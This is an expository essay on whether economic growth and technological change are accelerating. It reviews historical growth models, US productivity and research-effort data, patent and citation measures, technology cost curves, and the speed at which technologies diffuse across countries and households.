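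Roodman thinks the infinities should be neither taken literally nor dismissed. He argues that acceleration is easier to explain than steady growth. In Robert Solow's standard model, growth settles at a constant rate because Solow assumed that technology and the workforce grow at constant rates. If technology also depends on investment, higher output leads to better technology, which raises output further. Roodman's example starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Doubling all four makes output four times as large, because twice the resources are used twice as well. Reinvesting this larger output at the same rate triples all four in the next generation, so output rises ninefold to 36.

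The same feedback can drive output down. When Roodman added natural resources that economic activity depletes to his model, output shot up and then collapsed to almost nothing. He takes the singularity to mean that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

### Hanson's separate growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson takes the common division of history into hunting, farming and industry and models them as separate growth modes. Each mode is a long period of roughly constant exponential growth, followed by a much faster one.

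He fitted two versions to DeLong's series, after replacing Deevey's early figures with newer ones. The simpler version adds together four exponential curves with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Hanson found the 58-year curve hard to interpret, since it seems to serve mainly to smooth the change from farming to industry. He preferred a version with three modes, which combines an old mode x with a new mode y as

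(x^c + y^c)^(1/c).

When c is 1, this is ordinary addition. A larger c makes the switch more sudden, and a c close to zero makes it very gradual. The fitted value of c was 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.09 for the change to industry. Hanson attributes the difference to farming having competed with hunting for land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other.

In this version, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it doubles every 6.3 years under industry. The average error is 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola. But Hanson's version has eight adjustable constants and a hyperbola needs at most three, so some of the improvement comes from the extra constants.

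World output hasn't yet reached the 6.3-year doubling time, which corresponds to growth of more than 11% a year. In Hanson's fit, the industrial mode became dominant only in 2020. He thought the world was partway through a slow transition, with output then doubling about every 15 years. Yet by Roodman's figures, output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. When Hanson refitted his preferred version to data ending in 1900, it predicted a 22-fold rise in output during the twentieth century, while the simple sum of exponentials predicted a 35-fold rise. The actual rise was 37-fold, so his preferred version isn't clearly the better guide.

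Hanson projected a further mode by assuming that the next change would be similar in size to the earlier ones. In his preferred version, each new mode shortened the doubling time by a factor of between 150 and 240, so another such change would shorten it from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. He called this estimate remarkably precise, but the precision is misleading because it comes from three earlier changes, one of which is the switch from growth of animal brains to growth of the human population. The simple sum of exponentials gives anything from about 18 days to four years.

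For the hunting mode, Hanson's series contains only two population figures from before 10,000 BC, and the second may be wrong. They are about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. The half million comes from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss, who multiplied a population density by an inhabited area. Roodman redid the multiplication and got 9.65 million. He wrote to Weiss, who readily assumed that the paper contained a mistake. With the larger number, the population would have shrunk before farming began. The average growth over the two million years would be the same, but there would be no sign that it was steady.

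### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, examined the population data that both sides use. He found almost no evidence that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. When he fitted the growth equation to population estimates up to 1700, the plausible range for B was about −0.2 to 0.5. This range includes zero, so those estimates are compatible with plain exponential growth.

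Whether population growth appears to have sped up between the start of farming and 1600 depends on a guess about the population in the year 1. McEvedy and Jones put it at 170 million, while Johansen and Sornette use 300 million. Starting from four million people in 10,000 BC, the lower figure means that population doubled about every 1,850 years until the year 1. It then doubled about every 950 years to reach about 545 million by 1600 on McEvedy and Jones's figures, so the growth rate nearly doubled. With 300 million, population doubled about every 1,600 years before the year 1. Johansen and Sornette also say that the next doubling took slightly more than 1,600 years, so on their figures growth did not speed up over this period.

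In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the year 1 figure was too uncertain to settle anything. But he pointed out that after 1500, when the data are better, growth clearly accelerated over several centuries. A smooth curve with random shocks fits this period without extra assumptions, while separate exponentials fit it badly. He also thought that people believe in distinct revolutions largely because of the same kind of historical guesswork that Garfinkel rejects.

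Garfinkel replied that one slow, messy transition could also take several centuries. The population surge after 1500 owed much to the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas, which could not be repeated. He also thought that farming and industrial societies differ too deeply for one equation to cover both. Before industrialization, for example, nearly all energy came from plants and muscles, most people were uneducated, and organized research barely existed. Christiano answered that a long list of causes makes a sudden jump harder to explain, because all those causes must have changed at about the same time.

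One explanation is that the causes triggered one another. Garfinkel cites the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that expanding trade raised English wages, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing. England also had cheap coal to run them. Once the machines began to pay for further invention, growth could sustain itself. This account makes a transition lasting a few centuries plausible, but it doesn't show that earlier growth was steady.

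Roodman also replied in the comments. He objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, which was Kremer's result. Any B above zero leads to a singularity, and Roodman's own estimate of 0.55 is just outside Garfinkel's range. He added that nobody can say which model fits better without specifying how random errors behave, which Garfinkel and Hanson had not done. But Roodman was open to the idea of jumps. He particularly liked the radiocarbon studies in Garfinkel's paper, which suggest that population surged in several regions when intensive farming began. He agreed that his own model's trouble with the industrial revolution also suggested jumps.

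The two views have similar implications for the future. Christiano suggests that if growth accelerates smoothly, the wait for the next acceleration should be a small multiple of the current doubling time, which would mean decades, although he described his overall expectation as "maybe, maybe not". If growth comes in jumps, another jump is possible, and Roodman noted that repeating Hanson's pattern would bring ever faster growth modes at ever shorter intervals, which also ends in a singularity. Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, concludes that a growth explosion this century is plausible on either view, though the case is somewhat weaker if growth comes in jumps.

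The case for expecting another economic revolution seems much weaker than the case for smooth acceleration. Two revolutions thousands of years apart can't establish how often such changes happen or how large the next one would be. Hanson suggests that a new mode of growth becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size or density, but nobody knows where the next threshold lies, or whether there is one. Smooth acceleration at least has a mechanism, in which more people produce more ideas and those ideas support more people, but this loop has stopped working.

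### Why output stopped producing more people

For most of history, people used extra output to raise more children. But the number of children a woman can bear limits population growth, and in the last two centuries technology improved fast enough for output to grow faster than population could. Scott Alexander, in *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*, credits Christiano with the suggestion that England reached this point around 1650. Income per person rose as a result of this faster growth in output.

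Biology would eventually have stopped the world's population from following von Foerster's curve. From the early 1990s onwards, the curve required growth of more than about 2.8% a year, the rate at which a population doubles every 25 years. But growth fell behind the curve before reaching this limit, because richer families chose to have fewer children. The average fell from 4.97 children per woman at the birth rates of the early 1950s to 2.47 at those of 2015–2020. The economist Oded Galor argues that advancing technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each.

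Extra income now tends to reduce births, which reverses the last step of Kremer's loop. A commenter on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* points out that Kremer adjusted his own model for this change, and argues that a growth model that fits the past well will naturally stop working at some point. Alexander says population left von Foerster's path in 1961, but it stayed above that path until the 1990s. His date fits world output better, because its doubling time stopped shrinking around 1960. AI Impacts likewise finds that the acceleration in DeLong's series slowed during the twentieth century and then reversed.

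Growth can continue after the loop ends. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* assumes that new ideas get harder to find as people discover the easier ones. With a constant number of inventors, percentage growth would then keep slowing. Steady growth requires the number of inventors to rise exponentially, and accelerating growth requires it to rise faster than exponentially, which it could do only as long as more output meant more people. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that this can explain both the acceleration over the last 10,000 years and the steady growth of income per person in the leading economies over the last 150.

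Machines now do much of the work that extra people would once have done. But, as Alexander puts it, "tractors can't invent things", so a richer world gets more machines without a matching increase in inventors, unless AI can do the inventing.

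## Modern records of productivity, research and invention

From the late nineteenth century onwards, economists have yearly figures on output, hours worked and capital for the United States, so they no longer have to infer output from guesses about population. The country has also been at or near the technological frontier for most of that time, so copying from richer countries explains little of its growth. If technological change has kept accelerating, the acceleration should be easiest to see in these records.

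US output per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. The economist Robert Gordon breaks this growth down by period in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). The figures in the table are average annual growth rates in percent.

| Period | Output per person | Output per hour worked | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1920 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.5 (from 1890) |
| 1920–1970 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
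| 1970–2014 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

*Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2023) uses a different series, which runs from 1830 to 2018. The series stays close to steady growth of about 1.6% a year, with no lasting increase in the percentage rate. It rises nearly 20-fold over the 188 years.

US output per person has grown at a fairly steady 2% or so a year since 1870, doubling roughly every 35 years. If each doubling had taken 68% as long as the one before, as on Roodman's curve for world output, the fourth would have been complete by about 1956 instead of about 2010.

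Measured output can grow exponentially even if technology doesn't. Statisticians compare each year's products with the previous year's at a common set of prices, then chain the yearly growth rates together. Horii shows that the growth rate measured this way can stay constant forever, at 2% for example, if inventors add the same number of new products every year. For this to happen, older products must keep getting cheaper relative to newer ones, and people must spend little on the very old ones.

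### Total factor productivity

Total factor productivity (TFP) excludes growth from longer working hours or more machines, but it is still only a rough measure of technology, because social progress can also raise it without any new invention. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) cites an estimate that 20 to 40% of US labour productivity growth over sixty years came from a better allocation of talent, as women and black men entered occupations that suited them.

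In Gordon's figures, total factor productivity grew about four times as fast between 1920 and 1970 as in the thirty years before, and about three times as fast as afterwards. Growth in output per person was steadier, partly because hours worked per person fell between 1920 and 1970 and then rose as more women took paid jobs. Gordon attributes the rise and fall in productivity growth to a single cluster of inventions, including electricity, the internal combustion engine, modern chemistry and indoor plumbing, which people could exploit only once. He regards the faster productivity growth of 1995–2004 as a brief interruption of the slowdown after 1970.

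Philippon doubts there was a slowdown to explain, at least in the United States. Economists usually assume that TFP grows exponentially (dA = g·A·dt, where A is its level and g a constant). Philippon proposes that it grows linearly, or additively (dA = b·dt, where b is a constant).

US total factor productivity has risen by roughly the same amount each year since 1947, about 0.0245 if the 1947 level is set to 1. That amounted to 2.45% growth in 1947, but only about 1.2% by 1987. Adding 0.0245 a year gives a level of about 2.8 by 2019, while constant growth of 2.45% would have given 5.7.

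To test the two rules, Philippon fitted each to data from 1947 to 1983 and used it to predict the next 36 years. The additive rule came close, while the exponential one predicted far too much growth. He then made rolling ten-year forecasts for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019. The additive rule did better in every country, and the exponential rule's errors were typically 30 to 60% larger. Even in Taiwan, where TFP rose fivefold between 1955 and 2017, its path was close to a straight line.

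Output per hour can still rise by a larger amount each year under the additive rule, because better technology makes it worthwhile to give each worker more machines, which raises output further. The yearly gain in living standards therefore keeps growing in dollars, while the percentage growth rate gradually falls towards zero.

A single additive rule fits longer periods less well. Philippon needs a break around 1930, when the yearly US increment more than tripled. For earlier centuries he uses British output per person, adjusted to approximate TFP, and finds one break between 1650 and 1700 and another around 1830. As a percentage of TFP at the start of each era, the yearly increment was 0.35% for the era that began around 1650, 0.82% for 1830 and 3.26% for the 1930s. So growth accelerated over the centuries, but in a few jumps, and within each era the percentage rate fell. The early figures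 are uncertain because Philippon has no data on British working hours, which probably rose after 1650.

The two rules differ in how much an invention raises later output. Philippon considers what would have happened if the productivity boom of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier. Under exponential growth, all later progress multiplies the early gain, so US output today would be about twice as high, which he finds wildly implausible. Under additive growth, output would be about 15% higher.

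Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, tested the idea more formally. They started with strong odds in favour of the exponential model in 1890 and updated them as its ten-year forecasts succeeded or failed. The data up to 1960 were inconclusive, but by 2022 the probability of the additive model was close to one. They also found that professional economists' forecasts resemble those of the additive model. However, they now claim only that the additive model outperforms the exponential one in most of the 23 countries, and they accept that a model with mildly accelerating increments might pass the test.

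A commenter in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* cites a critique that finds exponentials fit better over longer periods. On this view, the straight line fits recent data better more because of how each model treats random errors than because of how TFP grew. Philippon also located the breaks in the linear trend after the fact, which helps the linear model fit past data. It is therefore doubtful that TFP follows a straight-line law. But Gordon and Philippon agree that percentage growth in American TFP has been lower in recent decades than in the middle of the twentieth century, which is what matters for the question of acceleration.

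### The growing research effort

Meanwhile, the number of people looking for new ideas has risen enormously. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

If research productivity were constant, twice as many researchers would produce twice the growth rate. In their earlier working paper of the same name, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured the output of research for the whole US economy as average TFP growth in each decade. They measured the input as the number of researchers that spending on research and other intellectual property could have paid for. To calculate this number, they divided that spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This method also counts less talented researchers as fractions of a researcher, to the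 extent that they are paid less.

By this measure, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while TFP growth fell by a little less than half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5.1% a year. Warsh's *The great productivity stagnation* quotes a summary saying that research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growth constant.

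This could be misleading if the economy had added more products. Suppose ten researchers can always improve one product by 2% a year. An economy with a hundred products then needs a thousand researchers to grow by 2% a year, even though research on each product is as productive as ever. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at individual technologies.

| What researchers improved | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
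|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| Number of new drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Cancer survival | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold |
| Heart disease mortality | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |

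Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of about 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues added up research spending by 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers, and used patents to estimate how much of it went into semiconductors. Depending on what they counted, research productivity fell by a factor of between 8 and 26. Counting only Intel's research would have given a factor of 347, but Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

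For crops, the results depend more on what counts as relevant research. The figures in the table include only research on better seeds. When Bloom and colleagues added research on pests and weeds, the fall in research productivity for corn shrank to a factor of 12, and research productivity for cotton rose by 1.3% a year. Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015.

Bloom and colleagues used a different measure for medicine because life expectancy tends to rise by a fixed number of years per decade. For cancer and heart disease, they estimated the years of life saved by lower death rates and divided them by the number of published clinical trials. For cancer, this ratio fell from more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published trial in 1985 to just over one in 2006. But when they counted all cancer publications instead of only trials, research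 productivity fell by a factor of only 1.2 between 1975 and 2006. Publications are also a questionable measure of research effort, since scientists can split the same work into more papers.

Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity in semiconductors may have fallen so fast because research effort rose so fast. If researchers use up the easier ideas first, a larger workforce reaches the difficult ones sooner. They also cite Benjamin Jones's finding that inventors now file their first patent at a later age and work in larger teams, as one would expect if people must learn more before they can add anything new.

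### Are ideas or growth getting harder to find?

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage. They acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title for their paper. Philippon reports an objection by Alexey Guzey and others that Moore's law looks completely different when one counts transistors instead of doublings. Over 43 years, doubling every two years multiplied the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. Research effort grew only 18-fold, so the number of transistors added per researcher each year rose more than 100,000-fold.

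Both calculations are valid. A chip designer in 2014 added far more transistors than one in 1971, but contributed a much smaller fraction of a doubling. That fraction is the relevant figure for judging whether technological change can stay exponential. Its decline doesn't show that researchers have become worse at their jobs, or that each new idea is less useful in absolute terms.

Patents can be used to count ideas without assuming how much growth each should bring. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026) follows the patents of all US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research spending have risen on average, and there is no consistent sign that firms patent less for a given research effort. Patents differ in how much invention they represent, so firms could be filing more of them for smaller advances. However, the same study finds that the link between patenting and growth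 in a firm's labour productivity has remained fairly steady.

*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) finds that, among US manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, an extra dollar of research came to raise a firm's own productivity by more than it used to, while new technology went out of date faster. Together, these results could explain why more effective research within firms has not sped up growth across the economy. If a company invents a better process and a rival replaces it two years later, both get a good return on their research, but much of the second company's gain replaces the first company's.

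The data on research effort are also incomplete. Jones and colleagues point out that formal research spending covers only part of innovation and that figures from before the Second World War are usually missing. A mechanic who improved a machine in 1930 would not have appeared in a research budget, but an engineer doing the same work today probably would. Some of the 23-fold rise may therefore be work that has moved into research departments. And if researchers increasingly duplicate one another's work, doubling their number will produce less than twice as many ideas. Bloom and colleagues considered this too, and note that research productivity would still have fallen substantially even if the growth of research effort were cut in half.

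The most secure conclusion is that research spending has risen much faster than productivity growth has. This rules out a simple model in which more researchers automatically mean faster growth. It leaves open whether ideas have become rarer, smaller in effect or just shorter-lived.

### Breakthroughs in patents and papers

In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021), Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Matt Taddy tried to identify important inventions by comparing the wording of millions of US patents granted since 1840. They scored a patent highly if it was unlike earlier patents but similar to later ones. The first patent to describe a telephone, for example, should contain words that were rare beforehand and common afterwards. They called the top-scoring tenth of patents breakthroughs.

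Breakthroughs came in three waves. The first was in the 1870s, when inventors developed the telephone and electric light. The second ran from about 1920 to 1935 and included many advances in chemicals and plastics. The third began in the mid-1980s with computing, telecommunications and genetics. The second wave came just before or during the fastest productivity growth in US history, while the third coincided mostly with slow growth. If invention had been accelerating steadily, the number of breakthroughs should have kept rising, without long lulls between waves.

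It is hard to compare the size of the waves with this method. The wording of patents and the quality of the scanned text have both changed since 1840, so Kelly and his co-authors adjusted each patent's score for the average in its year. This helps identify patents that stood out in their own time, but makes it harder to tell whether a typical patent became more important.

Citations suggest a more pessimistic picture. *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) analysed 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents using a score based on what later authors cite. A later paper counts as +1 if it cites the original paper but nothing from the original's reference list, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only papers from the reference list. The disruption score is the average of these values. A score near +1 suggests that the paper made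 earlier work unnecessary, and one near −1 that it built on that work.

Between 1945 and 2010, the average disruptiveness score for papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field. For patents, it fell by roughly 80 to 90% between 1980 and 2010. Yet the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. The average fell largely because researchers published many more papers that were not disruptive. That would mean that science had become less productive, but that major discoveries had continued at a steady rate.

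Holst and co-authors argued in a 2024 reply that missing data had produced much of the decline. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can be counted as citing both that paper and its references. Every paper that cites it therefore counts as +1, which gives it a perfect score. Records without references were much more common among older papers, often because the database had failed to capture references that existed. A fault in the plotting software had hidden this cluster of perfect scores. When Holst and co-authors removed the affected records, most of the decline disappeared.

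Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a statistically significant decline remains even when they exclude those records. That may well be true, but the remaining decline is much smaller than the original headline figures. Authors also now list more references, which gives later authors more chances to cite both a paper and something it cites. The disruption score is therefore weak evidence that invention has either collapsed or accelerated.

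### Performance curves

The case for rapid technological change is strongest for single technologies. The Performance Curve Database at the Santa Fe Institute, an American research centre, contains cost histories for many products. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from the AI-evaluation organization METR, uses a selection of the database's 66 technologies to show progress before modern AI, since the cost histories end in 2013. Each technology has its own unit of cost, so readers can compare how quickly costs fall but not how expensive the technologies are.

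In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), Doyne Farmer and François Lafond used this database to test a generalized form of Moore's law. They assumed that the cost of each technology falls by a constant average percentage each year, with random shocks that permanently shift its path. Solar panels, for instance, had been getting cheaper by about 10% a year, while computer hardware improved several times faster. They then made thousands of forecasts as if from various points in the past, and the errors were about as large as their model predicted.

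These curves show exponential progress at very different speeds, with no general acceleration in percentage terms. The sample also favours technologies that improved, because people tend to keep long records of those, and Farmer and Lafond left out some that showed no clear improvement.

Information technology seems to have improved faster than exponentially. In *Superexponential long-term trends in information technology* (2011), Béla Nagy, Farmer and two colleagues examined six data series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which began in the nineteenth century. For all six, they could reject growth at a constant exponential rate but not growth with shrinking doubling times. This agrees with Kurzweil's calculation that computing power per dollar doubled faster and faster over the twentieth century.

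The result is strong evidence of acceleration, but only within information technology. The series also combine very different machines, from mechanical calculators to microchips, so they can accelerate whenever a faster-improving technology takes over. Nagy and colleagues questioned whether the trends were sustainable.

Progress on some technical problems has slowed instead. The METR note gives the history of the exponent that describes how fast the work of multiplying two large matrices (tables of numbers) grows with their size. Mathematicians lowered the best proven value from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, but six improvements after 2010 lowered it by only 0.0024 in total. Some slowing was inevitable because the value can't go below 2, but these last improvements were tiny compared with the distance that remained.

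### Why fast computers have not meant fast growth

A technology that improves by 35% a year can exist in an economy whose productivity grows by only 1 or 2%. Part of the explanation is its weight in total spending. Suppose computing accounts for 2% of spending and improves by 35% a year, while productivity in everything else grows by 1%. Overall productivity then grows by about

0.02 × 35% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.7%.

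Computing adds 0.7 percentage points to economic growth every year, as long as its share of spending stays the same. After 43 years a chip would hold hundreds of thousands of times as much, but the economy would still be growing at the same rate. Steady exponential improvement in one industry therefore doesn't make the whole economy grow faster and faster. Growth would speed up only if computing improved even faster, took up a larger share of spending or helped other industries improve faster.

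Computing's share may also fall. When the price of computation drops by a quarter, people must buy about a third more of it to spend the same amount. If they buy less than that, computing's share of the total shrinks even as computing becomes more abundant. In the example, a fall in its share from 2% to 1% would cut overall growth from 1.7% to about 1.3%.

Transistors are also an intermediate product, and doubling the number on a chip doesn't make the programs it runs twice as useful. If every doubling brings the same benefit, exponential growth in transistors gives only linear growth in usefulness. A spreadsheet user gained a great deal when recalculation time fell from a minute to a second, but would hardly notice a further fall to a sixtieth of a second. New uses, which somebody has to invent, can restart the gains, as video did when computers became fast enough for it.

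### How much growth the statistics could miss

Perhaps the acceleration is real and the statistics fail to record it. Statisticians struggle to put a value on free services and better quality, especially when a new product replaces an old one. New technology can also distort TFP for a while. A firm that spends years redesigning its work around new software uses up labour and money, but the statistics count little of what it has built as output. Productivity looks too low at first and too high later, when the firm benefits from the redesign. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

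A study summarized in the *International Productivity Monitor* (2026) estimates that standard figures may understate US TFP growth by up to 1.6 percentage points a year. Adding all of that to Gordon's 0.6% for 1970–2014 would give 2.2%, slightly above the mid-century peak of 1.9%. This calculation favors the recent period because it applies the maximum error to all 44 years and assumes that the earlier figures were accurate.

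Official statistics also missed much of the benefit of electric light, antibiotics and running water. The economist William Nordhaus showed in the 1990s that conventional price indexes had overlooked most of the fall in the cost of lighting since 1800. Correcting an error of the same size in every period would raise all the growth rates equally and leave the trend unchanged, so mismeasurement could hide an acceleration only if the error had grown.

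International evidence also counts against a large hidden speedup. The same study finds much smaller J-curve effects in Europe and Japan, yet productivity growth slowed more there than in the United States. Philippon measures each country's TFP gains as a fraction of the US level in 1947. By this measure, the yearly increase in the euro area fell from 0.037 in 1947–1990 to 0.016 in 1991–2019, and Japan's fell from 0.029 to 0.012. Part of the decline came from the end of catch-up with the United States, but the later increases in both were also smaller than the American 0.027.

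Mismeasurement could plausibly hide the difference between slightly slower and slightly faster growth, but not the doubling every decade that Kurzweil described, which would have raised TFP growth from 1% in 1970 to 32% by 2020.

Measures that don't depend on prices show no such speedup either. According to Bloom and colleagues' figures, US life expectancy rose by about 3.8 years per decade in the first half of the twentieth century and by 1.8 years per decade after 1950. Women's life expectancy in the country where it was highest at the time rose by a steady 2.4 years per decade from 1840. Crop yields grew at a roughly constant or falling percentage rate, and the number of new drugs per year showed little trend from 1970 to 2015. Large unrecorded gains are more likely in software, communication and entertainment, where output has no natural unit and people get much of it for free.

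## How fast new technologies spread

Adoption records count the people, firms or countries that use a technology, so they can show a speedup even when productivity growth slows. They also don't require a price index. However, "using" a technology can mean anything from owning one telephone to running a whole factory on electric motors.

### Adoption lags across countries

An adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries, from steamships and railways to personal computers and the internet. The average lag was 45 years, and newer technologies had shorter lags.

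Few countries recorded when they first used a steamship or a telephone, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the shape of later growth. In simplified form, their equation is

m = a + b·t + c·ln(t − T) + income terms,

where m is the logarithm of the amount in use (tons of shipping, for example), t is the year and T is the year the technology arrived. The constant a differs between countries, while b and c come from US data and apply everywhere. The term ln(t − T) rises by 0.69 between the first and second years after arrival, but by only 0.02 between the fiftieth and fifty-first. A country whose use is still climbing steeply must therefore have started recently. For steam and motor ships, the method gives arrival dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, so the US lag was 25 years.

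The method often fails. In their 2008 working version, Comin and Hobijn had enough data for 1,278 country-technology pairs, but in 394 of them the estimated arrival came more than ten years before the invention. They kept 836 pairs, with an average lag of 47 years between invention and adoption and a median of 35. On average, the lag shrank by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. This trend was about as steep before 1950 as afterwards, so computers and post-war globalization can't have started it.

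Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) extended this work to 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* and found an average lag of 41 years. The table gives a selection.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 78 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Passenger aviation | 1903 | 28 |
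| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Solar power and electric cars don't fit the trend. The lag for electric cars is counted from a 1973 General Motors prototype. It would be far longer still if counted from the 1890s, when electric cars were already on sale.

As with Toffler's figures on household appliances, the lags for the newest technologies are too short because slow adopters are missing from the data. Comin and Hobijn used only countries with more than ten yearly observations, and their data ended in 2003, so they left out any country that took up the internet after about 1993. Because the internet's invention is dated to 1983, no lag could be longer than about ten years. In Fink and colleagues' results, the 99th percentile for the internet is exactly ten years. But the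 missing countries can't explain why lags fell between steamships and aeroplanes. Records of air travel cover most of the twentieth century, so they would show lags of 70 or 80 years if these were common.

Much of the trend comes from poorer countries catching up. According to Fink and colleagues, for each year later that a technology was invented, the lag is 0.68% shorter in advanced economies and 1.22% shorter in developing ones. Over a century, that would halve the lag in advanced economies and cut it by about 70% in developing ones. So technologies have spread faster in advanced economies too, but the speedup there is much smaller than the world average suggests.

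### Arrival and depth of use

A country can get a technology early and still use little of it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) fits a common adoption curve to 25 technologies in 139 countries, shifting it sideways for late arrival and downwards for light use. It finds that adoption lags in rich and poor countries have converged over the last two centuries, while intensity of use has diverged. Late arrival accounts for a significant part of the growth in the income gap between countries in the nineteenth century, and light use accounts for its growth in the twentieth.

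Fink and colleagues estimate that developing countries use a typical technology about 53% as intensively as advanced countries do. They put the average at about 28% for the telephone, 24% for cars and 44% for the internet. For 4G it is 135%, but those data include everyone within reach of a network, even people who don't own a phone.

In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that the spread of technologies no longer follows the logistic S-curve once the data include how much each adopter uses them. The share of homes with a telephone can't rise above 100%, but the number of calls can keep growing for decades.

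### American households

Popular accounts of faster adoption usually rely on a chart of American households. Our World in Data's *Share of United States households using specific technologies* (2017) combines many sources into one series running from 1860 to 2019. DeSilver's *Chart of the Week* (2014) used a similar chart under a headline about the "ever-accelerating rate of technology adoption". The City of Phoenix's *U.S. Smartphone Penetration hit 90% 10x Faster than Flush Toilets* (2019) cites a calculation, based on the Our World in Data chart, of how long technologies took to reach 90% of households: 74 years for the car, 66 for the telephone, 50 for electricity and 27 for the computer.

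Even in this short list, the car came after the telephone and took longer to spread. Television is a clearer counterexample, rising from about 9% of American households in 1950 to about 87% in 1960. By contrast, P2P Foundation's *Technology Adoption Statistics Show Acceleration over Time* gives 23 years for the internet to go from 10% to 88%, and 25 years for the mobile phone to go from 10% to 96%. Radio also spread fast, from about 40% of households in 1930 to more than 80% in 1940, during the Depression. Observational Epidemiology (2012) points out that the steepest curve on one version of the chart seems to belong to the video recorder, which was already over thirty years old.

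Most consumer electronics spread faster than the telephone, electricity and the car did, but not every technology spreads faster than the one before it.

Observational Epidemiology attributes much of this difference to the kind of product. Expensive goods that need heavy manufacturing have always spread slowly, even fairly recent ones such as the dishwasher, and later charts contain more small, cheap items. The Depression and the Second World War also held back many purchases between 1930 and 1945. Companies had to run wires to each house before people could use telephones or electricity there, while a television buyer in 1950 usually needed only a socket and a station within range.

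Reaction Wheel's *The Illusion of Acceleration* (2024) accepts that the data are fairly accurate but calls the usual reading of them "only partly true". It disputes the idea that faster adoption is a property of technology itself. A country that already has wires, roads and mobile masts can take up many new products more quickly than one without them, but only if the products can use those networks. A new technology that needs its own infrastructure may spread as slowly as electricity did.

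### When to start the clock

The time a technology takes to spread depends on when one starts counting. The 66-year figure for the telephone seems to start in 1903, because P2P Foundation counts 99 years to the telephone's peak in 2002. The 66 years would then end in 1969, which is 93 years after Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876. Both starting points are defensible, since the patent marks the invention and the later date leaves out years when few households could have had a telephone.

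The starting year for mobile phones is also a choice. The table includes figures counted from 1973, which Fink and colleagues use as the year of invention, and from 1994, when about 10% of Americans had a mobile phone, according to P2P Foundation's figures.

| Technology | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | Patent, 1876 | 90% in 1969 | 93 |
| Telephone | Apparent start of household data, 1903 | 90% in 1969 | 66 |
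| Mobile phone | Invention, 1973 | 96% in 2019 | 46 |
| Mobile phone | 10% adoption, 1994 | 96% in 2019 | 25 |

The mobile phone spread about twice as fast as the telephone, measured from the invention of each. Measuring the telephone from its patent but the mobile phone from 10% adoption makes the mobile phone seem to have spread almost four times as fast. That later start leaves out 21 years in which mobile phones were heavy, expensive or not yet on sale.

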